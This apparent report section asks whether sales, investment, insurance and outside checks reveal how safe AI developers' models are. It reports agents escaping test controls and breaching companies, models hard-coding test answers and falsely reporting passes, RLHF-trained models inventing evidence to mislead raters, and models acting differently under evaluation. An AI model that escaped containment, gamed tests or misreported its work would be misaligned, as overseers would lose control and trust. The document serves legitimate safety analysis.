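| **User learns of or suspects the error** | Paying programmers moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 at the same price | People rated answers they suspected were false above no answer |
| **User doesn't learn of the error** | METR's programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down | Voters on AI search rewarded irrelevant citations |

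The pattern fits this explanation, but the studies involve different people and tasks, and the programmers who switched models may have liked something other than accuracy. Arena's voters also chose the correct maths answer 74% of the time, so people who can see an error often penalise it even when it does not affect them. Whether an error would harm them probably matters more when they have to choose between a doubtful answer and none.

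Programming meets both conditions better than most work, because the person who asked for a program sees it crash. But a security flaw may stay hidden for years and then harm a customer. In law, an opposing lawyer may expose an invented case within weeks, but a badly drafted contract clause matters only if there is a dispute. In medicine, a wrong answer harms the patient, but a hospital may have paid for the tool, and it's possible that nobody will connect the harm to the answer. Renewals should therefore be better evidence of accuracy for some coding and legal tools than for medical ones. This is a prediction, since none of these studies compared renewals with error rates in law or medicine.

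An experiment extending Nahar and colleagues' design could test the condition directly. Researchers would tell a random half of the participants which answers were false and, separately, charge a random half for each false answer they accepted. If the condition is right, only people who faced both the corrections and the charge should come to prefer "unable to answer" to a doubtful answer. Kireyev notes that the method behind the refusal study would also work for hedging, so a company that sells a legal or coding tool could use its own logs to see whether its customers react to hedging differently from people chatting out of curiosity.

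## Whether buyers reward safer developers

Customers who can't tell whether an answer is honest may still judge the company that sells it. A developer could win customers and investors by being known for caution, and lose them after an accident. Nobody can assign reputations at random, so the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which outsiders compare a developer's sales before and after an event that changes what buyers know about it. Changes in sales are hard to attribute to the event, though, because AI developers rarely go a month without also changing their models or prices.

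### OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their security controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July (Avcioglu, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, 2026). Days later, Anthropic said its own agents had hacked companies during tests (ITPro, *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change*, 2026).

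A mistaken revenue figure soon made it look as though buyers didn't mind. Press reports put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September, but most of that increase came from the error in the second figure. OpenAI's finance chief later said the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The August figure isn't comparable with the $50 billion either, because it included the Microsoft income.

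OpenAI's quarterly revenue is a better guide. It rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the quarter that included the disclosure, and PYMNTS reports that the number of paying ChatGPT customers rose slightly. Business customers, who are the most likely to have security staff following such incidents, came to provide more than half of the revenue. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected this until the end of the year.

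These figures rule out a large loss of customers, but a moderate loss is still possible. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents, all of which would have raised sales regardless of the breach. If the breach cost OpenAI 5% of its revenue for the quarter, revenue would otherwise have been about $10.5 billion and growth about 58% instead of 50%. No outsider could have forecast the quarter closely enough to notice the difference. Anthropic, which grew by 47% in the same quarter, is a poor comparison because it had disclosed breaches too.

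Buyers also had little reason to feel threatened. The breach damaged Hugging Face, but OpenAI said it did not affect OpenAI's own customer data, products or services. Some customers may even have been impressed, since ITPro notes that the episode can look like a story about an AI too powerful to contain.

OpenAI's growth stopped in the autumn. This could be a delayed penalty for the breach, because businesses with annual contracts can't easily leave early. But consumers also spent less than OpenAI had expected, and they pay monthly, so any who objected to the breach could have left in August. The Journal's report does not mention the breach, and its sources mostly blamed the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2.

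### Downloads after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Consumers reacted much more visibly to a dispute in early 2026. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of War (the defence department) after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. OpenAI then announced a deal to supply the department instead. By Saturday, Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the top US app, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

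*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. The table shows how much each US figure changed from the day before.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
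| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude in-app revenue | +28% | +25% | not given |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude's daily in-app revenue, as well as its downloads, grew, with revenue up 60% in two days. It also reported a 775% jump in one-star reviews of ChatGPT. The revenue growth is stronger evidence, because people can leave a bad review without giving up the product.

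Deletions of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled on the Saturday, but the number of people deleting it may still have been small. At a hypothetical normal rate of one user in 1,000 per day, the increase would mean nearly four in 1,000 deleted it that day. ChatGPT's daily users were only 2% lower than the previous week, so much of the weekend's fall was probably the usual lull.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so people switching between them changed Claude's audience by a much larger percentage. Claude's daily users grew by about 27% over the three days. If the 60-to-1 ratio held in the United States, ChatGPT could have supplied all of Claude's new users by losing less than 0.5% of its audience. A consumer boycott large enough to transform a small rival would barely change the market leader's revenue.

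Several other things could have raised Claude's downloads:

- Claude was already rising. It ranked 124th in Apple's American app store on 28 January and had probably reached the twenties by 22 February.
- Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memory, which may have made it easier to switch from another assistant.
- The dispute put Claude's name in the news, which would have attracted some people whatever they thought of its safeguards.
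- Some people wanted to leave ChatGPT more than they wanted to reward Anthropic. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose 9% that Saturday, although Google had no part in the dispute.

People may also have been taking a political side, since President Trump had attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost the contract. Even those who downloaded Claude because of its safeguards were responding to a public refusal. They could learn from it what the company will sell to an army, but very little about whether its models are honest or stay within their instructions.

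Lee's data stop on 3 March, so they don't show how many new subscribers stayed. Those who did could bring Anthropic more revenue than their own subscriptions. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing, which describes people who use Claude privately and then persuade their employers to buy it. A researcher with company spending records could test whether firms whose staff subscribed that weekend were more likely to buy Claude within the year.

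The government reacted in the opposite way. By June, the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to department figures in Fortune (2026). It had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). Anthropic still names the Pentagon among the risks to its business (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

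Anthropic's total revenue can't show whether the company gained more than it lost from the dispute. Revenue rose by more than 140% in the following quarter, but the company's coding tool was selling very well at the time.

### What business buyers ask for

Companies that buy software often require a security review, in which their specialists question the supplier about its systems. Many also want proof that an outside auditor has checked how the supplier protects data, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's losses if, for example, an AI answer infringes someone's copyright.

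These demands mostly protect the buyer. OpenAI says the July breach affected no customer data. If so, an indemnity would have paid nothing. A security review could have found a problem only if it covered OpenAI's research systems, where the agents exploited several vulnerabilities.

An audit or certificate does more to make a developer eligible for a contract than to win it the contract. A bank may refuse to deal with a supplier that lacks one, but once every leading developer has one, certification can't explain the bank's choice among them. To see whether certificates bring sales, one could look at a developer that gained one partway through a year and compare its growth among regulated customers, such as banks and hospitals, with its growth among other customers.

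Buyers may respond more to terms that affect their own data. Mowshowitz lists data-retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter. He doesn't estimate how much these problems contributed, and he also blames unpopular models, which could explain the slowdown on their own.

Passing a customer's checks also makes a supplier harder to replace. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their software pipelines and compliance procedures that they won't switch to a competitor's better model. If so, customers may renew to avoid repeating that work with another supplier, so a renewal isn't a sign that they approve of Anthropic's safety record.

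A penalty would be easier to see among OpenRouter's customers because they can switch easily. Businesses there shifted much of their spending from Anthropic to OpenAI when it launched GPT-6 in September, less than two months after the breach became public. Any reluctance to buy from OpenAI mattered less to them than getting a better model.

### What investors paid for

Anthropic's value rose while some measures of its safety commitments fell. SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some numerical safety thresholds with looser descriptions. A year later it cut the score to 1.7. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell short. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that investors put $30 billion into the company that month, at a valuation of $380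 billion. Its last funding round before the share sale valued it at $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

The lower grades clearly did not deter investors. But Anthropic's run rate grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and late May, which is more than enough to explain the higher price. Measuring how much investors value safety would require comparing Anthropic with a company that had the same sales and a better safety record.

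Anthropic's legal form offers another test. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, which Anthropic gives as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares as a result.

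A discount of that kind would have been good evidence that investors took the commitment seriously and expected Anthropic to give up profit. The shares briefly fell below their listing price and then rose to 45% above it, which doesn't look like a large discount. However, the share price is a poor measure of how much investors value caution. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and investors who agreed with him would have little reason to pay less.

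OpenAI's investors became warier in the autumn, and the company cut the size of its funding round and its target valuation. The Wall Street Journal links their concern to OpenAI's finances, including its losses and about $750 billion of commitments to buy computing power.

### The commercial cost of caution

Safeguards can send customers to a rival. After the July breach, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with its usual closed AI model, which runs only on the developer's terms, but the model's safety restrictions blocked the work. Co-founder Thomas Wolf said the company tried several models before switching to an open one that it could adapt, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Wolf's company depends on open models, so he has a reason to tell this story, and the open model had other advantages, such as running on Hugging Face's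 own computers. Still, requests to study an attack can be hard to distinguish from requests to prepare one. A developer could reduce this loss of customers by relaxing the restrictions for security teams whose identity it has checked.

Delaying a release costs more. OpenAI's autumn gives a rough idea of what it costs to go without a strong new model. At the end of November, the company's revenue run rate of $50 billion was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion and a shortfall of about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. The true cost could be well below that, because the outlook may have been too optimistic and the weak model explains only part of the shortfall.

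Releasing a model too quickly can also be expensive. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". Some testing before release would pay for itself even if customers never noticed it.

The argument that competition weakens voluntary restraint starts from the difference between what an accident costs and what the developer would pay. Suppose a delay lowers the probability of a serious accident by $\Delta p$, the accident would do damage $H$ to everyone affected, and the developer would bear a share $s$ of it. If the delay costs the developer $C$ in lost sales, a developer that cares only about profit will wait only when

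$$s\,\Delta p\,H > C$$

Suppose a two-month delay costs a developer $2 billion in sales and lowers the risk of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point, and the developer would bear 10% of the damage. These figures are invented, except for the cost of $1 billion a month. The delay prevents $5 billion of expected damage, so it is worthwhile overall. But the developer saves only $0.5 billion of that, less than the sales it would lose, so it releases the model without waiting. If its rivals also waited, its customers would have fewer alternatives, and the cost of the delay might fall to $0.4 billion. The developer would then gain by waiting.

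The developer's share of the damage is small partly because accidents also hurt outsiders, as the July breach hurt Hugging Face, and competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any leading AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. A company that spends money on safety can therefore still be harmed by a less careful rival's accident.

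Anthropic's conduct partly fits the argument. It replaced its pause commitment with goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding. According to Mowshowitz, it will unilaterally let outside evaluators into the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Three days after dropping its commitment to pause development, Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract to keep its limits on military use. The difference in potential lost sales could explain both decisions. Refusing the Pentagon risked one customer's business, and new subscribers offset some of the loss, whereas pausing development would have risked sales to every customer. Competition seems to weaken the most expensive commitments first, which may include the ones that matter most in an emergency.

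Anthropic has made safety central to its brand, but its coding tool is a simpler explanation for why it overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. The February surge depended on a public refusal and on a rival taking the opposite side within a day. A developer that quietly holds back a risky model gets no such publicity, because its customers don't know about the risk they avoided.

Even if customers don't care about safety, governments could raise $s$ by passing laws that make developers pay for more of the damage they do to outsiders. In the example above, a developer that bore half the damage would save $2.5 billion by waiting and lose $2 billion, so it would delay the release even if its rivals did not.

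## What outside signals alignment research has

Sales are weak evidence of whether a developer's models are safe, but outsiders produce other evidence about alignment when they choose between answers, complain, suffer accidents, try to break safeguards, set insurance terms and inspect developers' work. A good outside check is independent, sensitive to the claim being tested, hard to optimise for, traceable to a cause and fast. Each of these signals has some of those properties.

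### Preference as a check in 2022

One of the best-known results in alignment research relies on human raters. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote fluent text but often ignored what people asked for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by having about 40 contractors write examples of good answers and rank the answers of early models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to score highly with it, and called the result InstructGPT.

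Raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 300 points on Arena's scale. They also preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

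The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is better evidence about a research method than a leaderboard rank is. The two models differed only in InstructGPT's training on human data, so that training explains its higher ratings. But OpenAI hired the raters, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a chat room, so the check was less independent than Arena's. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by recruiting other raters who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group.

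The method worked partly because GPT-3's faults were easy to see. When a user asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 suggested ideas for other stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Raters struggled to judge less visible properties, such as whether an answer was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking that question because raters had to guess too much about how people would use the answer.

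### How training on preference made it misleading

Training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong bias in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, and represents the strength of the training by a number, $\beta$. In the standard formula,

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\,\hat r(x,y)}$$

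Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $\pi_\beta(y \mid x)$ is the probability afterwards, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. Suppose the model was equally likely to give a candid or an agreeable answer before training, and raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score 0.2 higher. The trained model then gives the agreeable answer 55% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 73% at $\beta = 5$ and 88% at $\beta = 10$. A bias that barely matters when raters compare two finished models can therefore strongly affect the answers of a model trained on their choices, which may be part of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

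Training can also make errors harder for raters to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge answers from before and after training, with a bonus for judging correctly. People had three minutes per passage question and ten per program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
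|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward learned from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, reward learned from people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. They learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. Commercial developers use much larger models and may give raters more time or better tools, so the effect could be smaller in their models. Still, a model that defends its mistakes more persuasively would look better aligned to anyone relying on raters' judgments.

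AI judges can have a similar bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) argues that if a judge's scoring instructions count validating the user as support, training will amplify the validation.

### Complaints about models that cheat

Any user who reads a model's work can see some kinds of misbehaviour. A coding model that can't make a program pass a test may write code that returns the expected answer for that test and works for nothing else. Anthropic acknowledged this tendency in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and measured how much it had declined in the Claude 4 models in their system card (a report on a model's tests).

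In one task, Anthropic asked for a mathematical function and included a faulty test that expected 0.1526 when the right answer was about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 made its code return the wrong value and said that all the tests had passed, even when it was told to report faulty tests. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4 reported the error. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model cheated.

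| Type of task | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult problems, judged by monitoring software | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Difficult problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, no warning against cheating | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with a warning | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| Two sets of training tasks | 54% and 4% | 15% and 2% | 13% and 2% |

Anthropic reports an average fall of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. Averaging the six rates for each model gives the same figure for Sonnet 4 but about 61% for Opus 4. The difference may be because Anthropic corrected Opus 4's rate on impossible tasks with a warning, from 5% to 19%.

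The fall was large by either calculation, but it isn't clear that complaints caused it. Anthropic credits closer monitoring, changes to its training tasks and new tests, but doesn't separate their effects. It also designed the tests itself, so an outsider who distrusts the company learns little from the results. Later progress looks slower. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's figures. Opus 4.7 again cheated 45% of the time in the tests that Bowkis and colleagues cite, though the tasks may have changed between models.

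System cards can include bad news that users would probably miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

User complaints are quick and independent, but they are a poor guide to the cause of a problem. In April 2026, heavy users of Claude told Fortune (2026) that it increasingly ignored instructions and took inappropriate shortcuts. Those complaints could describe a model that had become less aligned. Fortune reported that Anthropic executives at first pointed to changes the company had already announced, before the company admitted the three faults in Claude Code.

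### Incidents and who found them

Accidents in the real world can reveal behaviour that a developer's tests missed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so the evidence didn't depend on the developer.

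Anthropic's breaches became public differently, because the company reported them itself. At the end of July, it disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that figure is even roughly right, outsiders had heard of only a small share of these incidents.

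Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling, in which recorded AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 30% to 62% a year across four databases. These totals are hard to interpret because, as Eling warns, the growth partly reflects wider use and changes in reporting. For example, if recorded incidents rose by 50% while use doubled, the rate per use would have fallen by a quarter.

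Researchers also need to investigate an incident before they can learn much about alignment from it. In the Hugging Face breach, agents tried to cheat and barriers failed to contain them. With better barriers, the agents would have behaved the same way, but the public would not have seen it.

### Contests to break safeguards

Some developers pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a system that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using the same method on every level.

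Such contests are harder to optimise for than votes, because participants can change tactics when the developer fixes a weakness. They also show which safeguard failed. But the developer chooses the target, the rules and the prize, and an unclaimed prize may mean only that few skilled people tried. Contests are also poor tests of a model's own aims, since they measure whether a determined person can make it misbehave, not whether it would misbehave unprompted.

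### What insurers' terms reveal

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so its prices should be a more reliable guide to risk than a developer's statements. Insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to an audit, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times.

So far the market for AI insurance is too small and cautious to reveal much. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise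 to cover a catastrophic incident.

Insurance premiums don't reflect the size of losses above the coverage limit. Suppose one developer has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss and another has a 2% chance of causing a $50 billion loss. Under a $50 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $1 million for either, so it has no reason to charge the second developer more.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An exclusion that applies to every AI system shows that insurers find the risk hard to price, but not which developer is safer.

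Insurance could become more sensitive to safety problems. The investor David Sacks suggested that an insurer might refuse to cover a company's executives if staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would penalise companies for ignoring warnings, but it might also discourage them from recording warnings.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside experts can look for problems before they harm anyone. Until recently, they mostly tested a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

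Embedded evaluators work inside the company instead. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays for the work. The two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

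OpenAI's programme began in November with four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would detect it, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

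The evaluators have less access than employees do. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on security or intellectual property grounds, and it chooses which staff Apollo's evaluators may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A critic said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but thinks the programme falls short of the September promise.

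These limits matter less if readers know about them, and Apollo Research secured the right to describe them publicly. Outside researchers can also have too little time. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they called the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

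Rival AI companies can also audit each other's models. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it found them weaker than its own reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks but better at following a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's. The second finding is more believable because OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish it.

### Failures that stay hidden or have not happened yet

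The main argument against all these signals is that they miss the most important failures, because they catch only those people can see. People complain about a fault only if they notice it, and a fault leads to an incident only if it has consequences. A model that behaves well only while people are watching would cause neither complaints nor incidents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seriously misaligned model has a 10% chance of causing a publicly known incident in a given year, and a well-aligned one has a 1% chance. If we start with a 50% probability that a model is seriously misaligned, an incident would raise it to about 91%, but a year without one would lower it only to about 48%.

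Years without a rare disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. Ruling out a constant yearly probability of $p$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ years without the event. For a 1% yearly risk, that is 300 years, and the risk won't stay constant while models become more capable.

Outside signals of capability also miss a great deal. Arena's text ranking, for example, did not reflect GPT-6 Astra's strength in mathematics. This counts against the idea that markets verify capabilities research. But a developer can still use a test with right answers to demonstrate a gain in mathematics that users overlook, whereas nobody has such a test for how a model would behave with far more power.

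Another reply is that incident records can improve. If the law required every developer to report the same kinds of events, along with how much people used its models, outsiders could calculate comparable rates. They could then use minor breaches to anticipate serious ones with the same causes. Developers can't report failures they haven't noticed, however, so reporting rules would complement embedded evaluators, not replace them.

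### Comparing the two sets of signals

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Signal | Independent | Sensitive to | Hard to optimise | Traceable to a cause | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Capability* | | | | | |
| Preference votes | Mostly | Everyday answers | No | Rarely | Weeks |
| Usage | Partly | Product appeal, price | No | Rarely | Days to weeks |
| Revenue | Partly | Usefulness to buyers | Partly | No | Months |
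| *Alignment* | | | | | |
| Paid raters | Partly | Visible faults | No | In experiments | Weeks |
| Complaints | Yes | Visible faults | Partly | After investigation | Days to weeks |
| Incidents | If outsiders find them | Faults with consequences | Partly | After investigation | After the harm |
| Jailbreak contests | Partly | Weak safeguards | Mostly | Often | Weeks |
| Insurance terms | Yes | Insurable losses | Unknown | No | Yearly |
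| Embedded evaluators | Partly | Possibly hidden faults | Unknown | Possibly | Months |

The outside signals for capability and alignment research are similarly independent and similarly hard to trace to specific work. Developers influence most signals of both kinds, and tracing a result to one piece of research nearly always takes a controlled experiment.

Users can recognise a model that ignores instructions about as well as one that writes broken code, so outside signals are nearly as sensitive to that alignment fault as to capability faults. They are much less sensitive to hidden aims, because only evaluators look for these directly, and evaluators need the developer's permission. Complaints arrive as quickly as votes, but no outside signal can give timely warning of a disaster that has no smaller precedent.

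User preference fails as a check on both alignment and capability. It is unknown whether alignment signals are easier to optimise than capability signals. For embedded evaluators, the answer depends on how often models behave differently when they recognise a test, and on whether developers train against the evaluators' findings until the tests no longer detect problems.
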